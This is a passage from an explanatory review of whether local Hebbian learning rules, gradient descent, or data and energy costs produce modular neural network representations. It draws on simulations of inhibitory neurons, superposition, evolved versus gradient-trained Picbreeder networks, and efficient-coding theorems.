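h is 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that stays silent, and 0.5 is each neuron's average activity. Neurons 1 and 2 are always in the same state, so each stimulus adds 0.025 to their connection. Neurons 1 and 3 are always in opposite states, so each stimulus subtracts 0.025 from theirs. After 20 stimuli, the connections inside each pair have reached 1 and those between the pairs have fallen to 0, which raises Newman's Q for the two pairs from −1/6 to its maximum of 1/2. Tsodyks and Feigelman proposed a rule of this kind in 1988. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype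 extraction* (2026) notes that under their rule, neurons that fire independently of each other end up with no connection.

The loop can continue after the stimuli stop. If neuron 1 fires by chance, the strong connection makes neuron 2 fire too, and the rule strengthens that connection again. But the same process can destroy the modules. A plain Hebbian rule never weakens a connection, so the connections between the pairs remain after training. Chance firing then spreads from one pair to the other, all four neurons fire together, and every connection gets stronger. The modules last only if something stops the pairs from firing at the same time. Inhibitory neurons can do this because they lower the activity of the neurons they connect to, while excitatory neurons raise it.

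### Why the modules need inhibition

*Inhibitory neurons control the consolidation of neural assemblies* (Bergoin, Torcini and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, roughly the ratio in the human cortex. Each neuron was an oscillator that fired once per cycle. A connection strengthened when its two neurons were at nearly the same point in their cycles and weakened when they were further apart. During training, one stimulus drove the first 40 excitatory neurons and another drove the other 40, in random order. The inhibitory neurons received no stimulus. Connections between excitatory neurons kept changing at rest, but about ten thousand times more slowly than during a stimulus.

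By the end of training, the excitatory neurons had formed two modules that fired in turn. The inhibitory neurons divided only during the long rest that followed, when each one came to receive signals from one module and inhibit the other. This kept the two modules firing at opposite points in the cycle, so the rule didn't rebuild the connections between them.

A network with only excitatory neurons also formed two modules during training but lost them afterwards. The modules were already firing almost in synchrony when the stimuli stopped. Without inhibition to prevent it, they synchronised, and the learning rule strengthened every connection until all the neurons were strongly linked.

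Bergoin and colleagues also tested a network in which each neuron could excite some partners and inhibit others, as neurons in most artificial networks can. Biological neurons generally do only one or the other, which is known as Dale's principle. The mixed neurons formed blurred modules, and the weak connections left between modules grew during the rest period until the modules disappeared. But this network also used a different version of the Hebbian rule, so the comparison doesn't show that breaking Dale's principle caused the failure.

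The network also needed at least M − 1 inhibitory neurons to keep M modules. When a network with three modules had only one inhibitory neuron, only two modules survived. Timing limits the number of modules too, because modules fire one after another and adding more shortens the gaps between them. Once the gap is shorter than the period in which the rule counts two neurons as firing together, neighbouring modules begin to merge.

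### Two kinds of inhibitory learning

In *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks*, Bergoin, Torcini and colleagues (2025) replaced the oscillators with spiking neurons and used spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The new model didn't need separate fast and slow learning rates. It again had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, with weak random connections between all of them. The network rested for five seconds and then trained for 35. In each second of training, a current made one half of the network (40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons) fire at about 50 spikes per second for 800 milliseconds, and then the network rested for 200 milliseconds.

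Bergoin and colleagues kept a Hebbian rule for the excitatory connections and varied the rule for the inhibitory ones. A Hebbian rule strengthens an inhibitory neuron's connections to the neurons that fire with it, so inhibition grows inside the stimulated half. An anti-Hebbian rule weakens those connections and strengthens the neuron's connections to the other half.

| Rule for inhibitory neurons | Where strong inhibition forms | Activity after training |
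|---|---|---|
| Anti-Hebbian | from each half to the other | one half fires rapidly and silences the other |
| Hebbian | inside each half | both halves fire about once per second, independently |
| Half of the neurons each | inside each half and between them | both halves fire slowly, with brief bursts in one at a time |

Modules formed in all three cases, but Bergoin and colleagues consider only the mixed case realistic. Its Hebbian inhibitory neurons keep each module from firing too fast, and its anti-Hebbian ones keep the two modules from bursting together. The Hebbian network would nonetheless have the highest Q. If every connection ends up either at full strength or absent, and excitation and inhibition are treated alike, its Q is 0.5, compared with about 0.4 for the mixed network and 0.3 for the anti-Hebbian one. It scores highest because its halves no longer interact at all, which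 would make it useless for any task that has to combine them.

### How modules last while learning continues

Engineers usually freeze an artificial network's weights after training, but a brain keeps learning, so its modules have to survive further changes to its connections. In the mixed network of Bergoin and colleagues, modules survived because of spontaneous bursts, in which most of the neurons in one module briefly fired together with no stimulus. Each burst strengthened the connections inside the module. These connections slowly weakened between bursts, but undoing the effect of one burst took about 11 seconds of ordinary firing. In a network that started with half-formed modules and received no stimulus, the modules became sharper over the next 4,000 seconds. A network of 1,000 neurons trained on ten stimuli kept its ten modules for four hours, the length of the simulation.

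The bursts could also repair damage. The network recovered its modules completely and kept them after Bergoin and colleagues randomised the inhibitory connections. When they randomised the excitatory connections, the modules partly returned within an hour but had disappeared by the twelfth hour. The 2023 network had seemed to store its memories mainly in the connections to and from inhibitory neurons, because those connections alone were enough for a short stimulus to revive a lost pattern. But that test covered only a brief response, while the later one covered 24 hours.

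Bergoin and colleagues' claim that their modules last without any control mechanism is only partly true. Each module bursts less often when there are more of them, so forgetting has to be slower too. The model therefore sets the rate of forgetting to 0.2 divided by the number of stimuli, and there is no obvious way for a synapse to obtain that number.

### Modules that form without any stimulus

A network can also become modular when nothing in its input is divided. Damicelli, Hilgetag and colleagues (2019), in *Topological reinforcement as a principle of modularity emergence in brain networks*, started from random networks of 100 neurons with about ten connections each. At each step, their rule picked a neuron at random and connected it to the unconnected neuron with which it had the greatest overlap:

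overlap = number of shared neighbours / (smaller number of connections + 1)

Two neurons that each have ten connections and share four neighbours, but aren't connected to each other, have an overlap of 4/11, or 0.36. Each time the rule added a connection, it deleted another at random, so the total number of connections stayed the same.

This rule also has a feedback loop. If it connects neuron i to neuron j, i now shares j as a neighbour with every other neuron that j connects to. The rule is then more likely to connect i to those neurons in later steps, so the group gradually becomes more densely connected. Q rose reliably across 100 starting networks, with 500 runs from each, and the result held in networks of 60 to 500 neurons. The number of connections never changed, so the increase can't be the kind that comes from thinning out a random network.

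Runs from the same starting network tended to produce the same modules. The rule built these from groups that by chance started with slightly more connections than average, which Damicelli and colleagues call "proto-modules". The modules have no function, because the network receives no input and performs no task.

Damicelli and colleagues then based new connections on shared activity, which a Hebbian rule can use, instead of shared neighbours. At any moment, each neuron was ready to fire, firing or recovering. A ready neuron fired if one of its neighbours was firing or, in some simulations, spontaneously. The rule connected each selected neuron to the one that had fired with it most often among those it wasn't already connected to. This also produced modules, but only when neurons with many shared neighbours tended to fire together. When that correlation was too weak, the network stayed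 unmodular, and the change from one outcome to the other was abrupt.

The idea has some biological support. Damicelli and colleagues cite a study that found two neurons were more likely to be connected the more neighbours they shared. But their rule isn't strictly local, since it has to compare a neuron with every possible partner to find the best one. It also tends to break the network into disconnected pieces if it runs too long, which they avoided by stopping after an average of three changes per connection.

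### Competition and distinct roles

The experiments so far concern structure, but representational modularity also requires neurons to respond to different things. With Oja's rule, they do so only when competition is added. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, added inhibition between the hidden neurons, so that only a few stay active for each image. The most active neurons change their weights to match the image more closely, and those that are active but below a threshold change theirs to match it less. Once a neuron responds strongly to one pattern, the others tend to learn different ones.

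Their faster version replaces the inhibition with a ranking of the neurons by input strength. The weights of the neuron with the strongest input move toward the image, those of one runner-up move away from it by a smaller amount, and the rest stay the same. Krotov and Hopfield trained 2,000 hidden neurons this way without labels. They then froze those weights and used labels to train only the output layer by gradient descent. On handwritten digits, the network's error was 1.52%, compared with about 1.5% for a network of the same size trained by gradient descent throughout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, its error was 49.25%, compared with 44.74%.

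Many of the neurons trained by the local rule learned strokes, corners or whole digits, while the weights of those trained by gradient descent looked speckled. Gradient descent also left large weights on pixels at the edges of the image, which are almost always blank, whereas the local rule set those weights to zero. Competition gave the neurons different roles, but they didn't each represent one digit. One neuron responded to both 2s and 4s, and another counted as evidence for a 7 and against a 0. Krotov and Hopfield describe the code as distributed over many neurons.

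Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, came closer to that with a layer divided into groups. In their main analysis, the hidden layer had 30 groups of 100 units, and each unit stood for a column of 80 to 100 biological neurons. The activities in each group always add up to 1, so one unit can become more active only if others become less so. The weight between input i and unit j is

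w = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))]

Here p(i) and p(j) are how often each is active, and p(i, j) is how often both are active. Suppose a pixel is on in half the images and a unit is active in one image out of 100. If the pixel is on every time the unit is active, the ratio is 0.01/0.005 = 2 and the weight is 0.69. If the two are independent, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. Each synapse can keep a running estimate of these frequencies, so the rule needs no error signal.

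Ravichandran and colleagues measured how concentrated the activity was by computing its entropy in each group. The entropy would be 0 if a single unit were active and 4.60 if all 100 were equally active. On handwritten digits it was 0.25, about the same as if 1.3 units shared the activity equally, and it stayed below 0.7 on all four image data sets. The constraint that a group's activities add up to 1 doesn't force the entropy to be low, since the activity could be spread evenly. Different images activated different units, though, and nearly all the units in a group were used over many images.

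The network also learned which pixels each group should receive. Every group started with 78 randomly chosen pixels out of 784, and a second rule regularly replaced the least informative ones with more informative pixels the group wasn't using. Within about 5,000 images, each group's pixels formed a compact patch, although the network had no information about which pixels were next to each other. Each unit then responded to a particular shape within its group's patch, so a whole digit activated about one unit in each of the 30 groups. The code is local within each group and distributed across groups. The units therefore separate well if the variables are the contents of each patch, but no single unit represents the digit.

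### How much of the modularity comes from the rule

Bergoin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a local rule can form and keep modules, but they determined where those modules would be by sending each stimulus to its own set of neurons. The rule then copied that division into the connections. Csordás and colleagues showed with their double-addition networks that gradient descent can do something similar.

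The local rule copies overlap between stimuli just as readily. When Bergoin and colleagues let their two stimuli share eight excitatory neurons in the 2025 model, those neurons became stable mixed-selective hubs with strong connections to both modules. In the 2023 model, neurons shared by both stimuli eventually joined one module or the other, but a larger overlap could merge the two modules. With eight shared neurons, the network needed at least 17 inhibitory neurons to prevent this.

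Supporters can reply that brains also receive divided inputs. The rule also did more than copy the stimuli, since the inhibitory neurons in the 2023 network received no stimulus and still divided into two groups. The excitatory-only network received similarly divided stimuli and lost its modules, so the division alone wasn't enough to preserve them. The networks of Damicelli and colleagues had no divided input. These replies support the claim that local rules can build and maintain structural modules. They don't show that the modules would match the parts of a task when no one has assigned those parts to different neurons.

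Ravichandran and colleagues built the groups into their Bayesian network, choosing their number and size and limiting competition to units in the same group. The network learned to concentrate activity in one unit per group and to give each group its own patch of the image. Accuracy was generally best with 50 to 200 units per group and worse with much smaller or larger groups. This is evidence that modules help a local rule learn, but not that the rule creates them. The modular networks in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* also have built-in groups with one winner each.

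Recent work on control tasks has the same limitation. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) say it is still unclear how a spiking network with feedback connections could acquire functional modules through local plasticity alone. They assign every neuron to a module before training, with one module for each action. Their learning rule also relies on a reward signal and an extra term that weakens connections carrying too much activity out of a module. The extra term improved learning when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, but changing how strongly they enforced the modules made little difference on a simulated moon landing.

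The tasks are also simple. The networks of Bergoin and colleagues only store which neurons fired together, so they have no separate abilities for a lesion test to compare. Krotov and Hopfield's method matched gradient descent on digits but did worse on photographs. The network of Ravichandran and colleagues reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.7% for a small network trained by backpropagation and 99.5% for a much larger image model trained the same way. Supporters can answer that most of these local networks had a single hidden layer, and Ravichandran and colleagues cite a Hebbian method with several layers that others have applied to ImageNet. Forward-Forward also produces small groups of neurons that respond to particular categories.

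When a local rule produces a more compact code than backpropagation, the cause may be a constraint applied with the rule rather than the rule itself. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, compared a competitive version of Oja's rule with backpropagation on three sets of video clips with sound. They treated a code as more compact if it retained less information about the input for the same amount of information about the correct category. The Hebbian code was more compact than that of a backpropagation network with equally sparse connections, but the Hebbian rule also kept all weights at zero or above. When Inoue and colleagues put the same restriction on shallow backpropagation networks, the codes were about as compact as the Hebbian one. The same problem affects claims about modularity,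 which is a different property from compactness, because a penalty on wiring can produce modules under gradient descent too.

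## The view that gradient descent leaves networks entangled

The argument against gradient descent is that it only lowers the error. The tidy and mixed codes for brightness and pitch can give equally accurate outputs, so nothing particularly favors the tidy code in a network that starts with random weights and has every hidden neuron connected to every output.

Cognitive scientists noticed this entanglement in small networks in the 1990s. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) describes it as well known that hidden layers trained by gradient descent tend to become fully distributed, with "no spontaneous emergence of modularity", and cites Plaut (1995) and Bullinaria (1997).

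Bullinaria's networks received a grid of 25 cells and were trained to identify which of nine patterns was on it and in which of nine positions. A hidden neuron that serves both tasks can get conflicting corrections. Suppose it connects to one pattern output and one position output, each with a weight of 1, and the errors at those outputs are 1 and −1. Backpropagation adds them and gets 0, so the neuron's incoming weights don't change even though both outputs are wrong. Separate neurons for the two tasks would avoid this, but gradient descent doesn't remove a connection just because it carries conflicting errors.

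Bullinaria then used simulated evolution to set how many hidden neurons the tasks shared. Each of the 200 networks in the population learned by gradient descent during its lifetime, and the best learners produced offspring. With 18 hidden neurons and the sum of squared errors as the objective, the population evolved almost completely separate neurons for the two tasks. With cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, it evolved fully shared neurons, and these networks learned better than the separated ones. With 36 hidden neurons, the squared-error populations sometimes became modular. Sharing neurons is therefore not always a defect, and in these simulations the usefulness of separation depended on the objective.

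Bullinaria's two tasks also shared the same inputs. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two additions, with separate inputs and outputs for each, and these networks did separate the two tasks under gradient descent.

### More features than neurons

Neurons can also end up with several roles because there are too few of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small trained networks to study why single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts. They attributed this to superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

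For example, two neurons can store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activities of the two neurons, feature 2 adds (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 adds (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero.

| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Totals for features 1, 2 and 3 | Final readings |
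|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With overlapping directions, a feature present alone comes through perfectly, two present together come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignore feature 3. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004 with overlapping directions and 0.05 with separate neurons. If each is present half the time, separate neurons do better, with an error of 0.50 against 0.56. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the same trade-off. When features are sparse (rarely present), superposition lets a network store more of them, but they interfere with one another and the network has to filter out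 the interference.

Interference remains a problem for interpretability. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the effect of interference on a network's weights a central issue for anyone who wants to go from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to analysing the whole model.

But superposition is weak evidence about the learning rule. In the example, the overlapping code has the lower error when features are rare, so any rule that minimises the same error well, including a local one, should tend to find it. The features also remain separable, since each has its own direction. Interpretability researchers search for these directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

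### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training a network by gradient descent toward one fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles a single concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. "Entangled" means that functions that ought to be independent interfere with each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which each concept has a single mechanism of its own.

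A network can give correct outputs even if its internal representation is fractured. Suppose a network has to output |x|, the distance of a point from a centre line. One network computes |x| in a single hidden neuron and passes it on with a weight of 1. Another uses one neuron for points on the right, max(0, x), and one for points on the left, max(0, −x), each with a weight of 1. Both networks give the correct answer everywhere. But if one weight rises to 1.5, the first network still gives equal outputs at x = 1 and x = −1, while the second outputs 1.5 at one of these points and 1 at the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) hypothesises that two representations can be equivalent on the observed data and still disagree under intervention.

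Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. The activity of each hidden neuron across all the pixels is also an image, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got randomly mutated offspring. The algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks, changed their weights, and gradually added neurons and connections. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue, and nobody set a target. One line of descent produced an image of a skull.

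Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to draw the same skull. They first tried to train the evolved wiring from random weights, but gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, gave that architecture new random weights, and trained it on the finished image for 100,000 steps. The image it produced looked identical to the original.

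The two networks differed greatly in their internal activity. The evolved one contained only 24 distinct patterns of activity. Left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The gradient-trained network had many fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output.

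Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made an eye wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke the symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the gradient-trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

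This evidence is visual, and Kumar and colleagues did not calculate a modularity score. The published figures show weights selected to present each network at its best while remaining representative. They also released the results for all the weights.

The gradient-trained network might be well organised along directions that combine several neurons, as Saha and colleagues found in networks trained on cognitive tasks. Kumar and colleagues tested this objection in two ways. They redrew the network's activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and it looked only slightly more organised. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which distorted the gradient-trained skull but left the evolved one symmetrical.

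The second check is good evidence about symmetry but weak evidence about separate features. If all the neurons in a layer have symmetrical patterns, any mixture of them is symmetrical too, so random changes should preserve the symmetry. Random changes would be much less likely to find a direction that controlled only the mouth. The gradient-trained network clearly lacks the evolved network's symmetry, but it could still have some separable features that neither check would find.

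Networks with the more common ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, also looked disorganised after gradient training, but there was no evolved ReLU network to compare them with.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which the networks acquired their features. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical early, between the 20th and 36th steps of their history, and resembled a face before they resembled a skull. Later images inherited that structure. Gradient descent fitted the finished skull directly, with nothing to make the network learn symmetry first. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) similarly argues that training usually finds patchwork solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify them once the predictions are good enough.

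### AI agents in place of people

Human taste might partly explain the tidy skull, since people like symmetry and recognisable faces. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, replace the human visitors. In each session, an agent chose parents over 20 generations of 15 images and then published one image to a shared archive. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced several images that looked like skulls, and Earle and colleagues examined the network behind one of them.

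They varied each weight by up to 1 in either direction and displayed the weights that changed the image most. The image changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight had a clear meaning such as "mouth opening". Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes the network as less fractured than the gradient-trained skull network but less cleanly disentangled than the one people evolved.

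This suggests that the smoothness doesn't depend on human judgement, but the evidence is a single skull, which was rougher than the human-evolved one. Earle and colleagues also compared it with the earlier gradient-trained skull instead of training a new network to copy it. They acknowledge that the difference between the skulls could affect the result, as could the difference between an evolving network and one with fixed wiring.

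The agents also had a general goal. They were instructed to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", although nobody gave them a particular image to match.

The agents' skull image may have lacked clean features partly because their images had a less varied history than people's. The agents kept returning to the same parent images and made smaller changes than people did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while one of the agents' lines reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Testing whether a varied history builds separate features would require many more networks.

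### What the skulls can show about gradient descent

The skull experiments compare whole search methods, which differ in more than how they change the weights. A 2011 experiment, reported by Kumar and colleagues, helps to separate these factors. Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original networks.

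| Search | Source of changes | Fixed target image | Network grows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder visitors | mutation | no | yes | some weights control recognisable features |
| AI agents | mutation | no | yes | smooth changes, but no clean features |
| Woolley and Stanley | mutation | yes | yes | larger networks than the originals |
| Gradient-trained copy | gradient descent | yes | no | most changes distort the image |

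The Picbreeder visitors and Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution, but only Woolley and Stanley had a fixed target, and their networks were more bloated. This is only a hint that a fixed target contributes to fracturing, because a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one. Kumar and colleagues also expect other methods that pursue a single fixed objective to produce fractured networks, but leave open whether gradient descent could avoid the problem if used differently. The table has no row for gradient descent without a fixed goal because nobody has yet established such a method.

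The comparison also doesn't include a local learning rule. Evolution in Picbreeder isn't local, because a visitor judges the whole picture and that judgement decides whether all the network's weights survive. This feedback is cruder than a gradient, which gives each weight its own correction, and it uses no signal available at a particular connection. If the evolved skull is well organised, a network can become well organised without local learning, but the skulls can't show whether local learning would have the same effect.

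The test also favours evolution. Kumar and colleagues studied how a network is organised by changing its weights and looking at the resulting picture, much as mutation changed the weights in every generation of the skull's ancestry. A lineage had a better chance of continuing if its mutants still looked interesting, so evolution could favour networks that changed in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that open-ended search favours networks that are easy to adapt. Gradient descent in their experiment had no such pressure, because the network only had to draw the right picture with its current weights. A closer comparison would add random changes to the weights during gradient training and require the network to keep drawing a good skull.

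The training data differed in a similar way. The gradient-trained network learned from a single image, which didn't show that a mouth can open or that an eye can close independently of the rest. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on several skulls, or on a very large number, to see whether it eventually represents their common symmetry, but they don't report such an experiment.

Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models comes from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had more than one mechanism for addition. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they argue that its internal fractures could remain even when its answers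 are right, as with the skull. If so, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it is fractured.

Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, which found many narrow rules for particular squares instead of one general rule for updating the board. This supports the claim that gradient-trained networks can be fractured, but it doesn't show that networks trained another way would be less fractured.

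Kumar and colleagues also suggest that fractured and entangled circuitry probably causes superposition. The example with three features and two neurons counts against this as a general explanation. Each feature there has a single direction, and the network stores nothing twice. The features interfere only because there are more of them than neurons.

### Specialised neurons under gradient descent

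Gradient descent can also produce neurons that specialise. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data that fell into 25 well-separated clusters. Each example consisted of 60 numbers. The first 25 showed which cluster the example belonged to, and the last ten were irrelevant. In each cluster, the answer was a nonlinear function of one of the middle 25 numbers. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to discover the clusters and the relevant number for each.

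Abedsoltan and colleagues first measured whether a neuron's incoming weights matched a single cluster. In this setting, the specialisation score is

S = √(a² + b²) / ‖w‖

Here, a is the neuron's weight on the number that marks the cluster, b is its weight on the number that determines the answer in that cluster, and ‖w‖ is the length of its whole weight vector. The neuron's score is its highest for any cluster. If a = 0.6, b = 0.7 and the only other weight is 0.3, the score is 0.95. A neuron counted as specialised if it scored at least 0.9.

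They then squared each specialised neuron's activity, averaged it within each cluster, and calculated what share of the total came from the neuron's own cluster. A neuron equally active in all 25 clusters would have a share of 4%. The table shows the results for four activation functions and includes only "active" neurons, the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the hidden layer's importance to the output.

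| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | More than half of activity from own cluster, as a share of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% |

Randomising the directions of the weights reduced the share of specialised neurons to zero, so chance can't explain the specialisation. It also appeared when the clusters' directions overlapped. But only about 10% of the active ReLU neurons were both specialised and mainly active in their own cluster, compared with about 42% for ReGLU. The activation function therefore made a large difference even though all the networks learned by gradient descent.

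Specialisation also made learning more efficient. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared the networks with a method that learns one set of important directions for all the data. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks did better as the number of clusters grew. Gradient descent can thus favour specialised neurons when they help lower the error. The paper also cites earlier cases of specialisation, including networks trained on modular arithmetic whose neurons came to represent different frequencies.

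These results contradict the claim that gradient descent always leaves single neurons entangled, but they contradict Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis less directly. The 25 clusters used only four kinds of nonlinear function, so several clusters needed the same kind of calculation. The ReLU network had about 600 specialised neurons, or 24 per cluster on average, and each set worked on its own cluster's input. The network could therefore be well separated by cluster and still learn the same function several times, which Kumar and colleagues would call fractured. A network with one hidden layer also has little opportunity to reuse calculations, so the experiment can't show whether gradient descent would reuse them in a deeper network.

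The data were also synthetic, with clusters that were much easier to tell apart than the topics in ordinary text. Whether these neurons count as modular depends on which variables are on the list. A neuron that is active only for inputs from one cluster responds to a single concept if the concepts are the clusters. But its activity can also depend on the number that determines the answer in that cluster, so it carries two variables if the list includes both.

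## The view that data and physical costs decide

The learning rule can't be the only thing that matters, since the activation function alone can change how far neurons specialise under gradient descent. Some researchers doubt that the learning rule explains the brain's modularity. A brain has to use energy to fire, fit its connections into limited space and work with noisy signals, and ordinary training includes none of these constraints. In their view, gradient descent also produces modules if training penalises such costs and the variables in a task vary independently enough in the data. Béna and Goodman mention a biological version of the idea, in which modularity is a by-product of evolutionary pressure to save energy on neurons and synapses.

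### How saving energy can separate two variables

Dorrell and colleagues worked out exactly when energy costs lead each neuron to carry a single variable. In their model, a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and a linear readout has to recover every variable perfectly. Activity can't be negative, because a real neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Many codes meet these conditions, and the model selects the one with the lowest cost:

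cost = ⟨Σ z²⟩ + λ · (sum of the squared weights)

Here z is a neuron's activity, the sum runs over all the neurons, the angle brackets mean an average over the data, and λ sets how much the weights count.

Suppose brightness (s₁) and pitch (s₂) each range from −1 to 1, average 0 and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron with unit weights has an activity of s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is the smallest constant that keeps the activity from going negative, since a larger one would waste energy. If the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ in the data is −2, for example, b is 2. The neuron's average squared activity is ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + b². Two separate neurons, with activities s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂, have a total of ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂². The first two terms are the same in both totals, so the difference depends only on the constants.

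| Combinations in the data | Lowest s₁ + s₂ | Cost of the mixed neuron (b²) | Cost of two separate neurons (b₁² + b₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full square | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| The square with its corners cut off | −1.2 | 1.44 | 2 |

On the full square, the dimmest light sometimes comes with the lowest tone, so the mixed neuron needs a large constant and separate neurons use less energy. With the corners cut off, the dimmest light never comes with the lowest tone. Each variable still reaches −1, so the separate neurons use as much energy as before, but the mixed neuron now needs a constant of only 1.2. Mixing saves energy whenever the lowest sum is above −√2 (about −1.41).

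One mixed neuron isn't enough to recover both variables, so a complete mixed code also needs a neuron for the difference. Adding it doesn't change the result of the comparison. The neurons (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 have a combined cost of 4 on the full square and 1.44 if all four corners are cut equally. Their squared weights have the same sum as those of the separate neurons, so λ doesn't affect which code has the lower cost.

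For any number of variables, Dorrell and colleagues proved that the cheapest code is fully modular exactly when every possible mixture costs more than its separate parts:

(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ · min sⱼ)²

The middle sum covers all pairs of different variables, and the inequality must hold for every set of weights w that mixes two or more variables. Each variable has an average of 0, and its sign is reversed if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest.

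With two variables, the condition can be drawn. Each combination in the data is a point, and a rubber band is stretched around all the points. The most efficient code is modular if the band contains the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where the matrix F has the squares of the variables' lowest values on its diagonal and the covariances, with their signs reversed, elsewhere. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the full square, but the cut corners come within 0.85 of the centre, so they cross the circle.

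The variables can therefore be correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as every combination of extreme values occurs. However, Dorrell and colleagues built a data set in which removing a single point changed the best code from modular to mixed. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect recovery. When they allowed small errors, very rare points no longer affected the best code.

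The weight penalty has no influence in this model because the input represents each variable separately. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which the variables overlap, as when one sensor responds to both brightness and pitch. The weight penalty then favours a hidden code that overlaps in the same way. It can mix variables that would otherwise separate, or keep variables apart when the overlap in the input works against the mixture that would save energy.

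### Tests with what and where

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea on nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Each input was an image with a single bright pixel. The network had to report which region of the image the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. The hidden neurons used ReLU, so their activity couldn't be negative, and training penalised both activity and weights.

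When every combination of "what" and "where" was equally common, the hidden neurons separated the two variables, but only with the biological constraints in place. Dorrell and colleagues then removed combinations from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid, and the more they removed, the more the neurons mixed the variables. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect, although it was a more drastic change. Correlating the variables while keeping every combination possible also caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes produced the same mutual information. The pattern was similar in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a network trained on realistic images.

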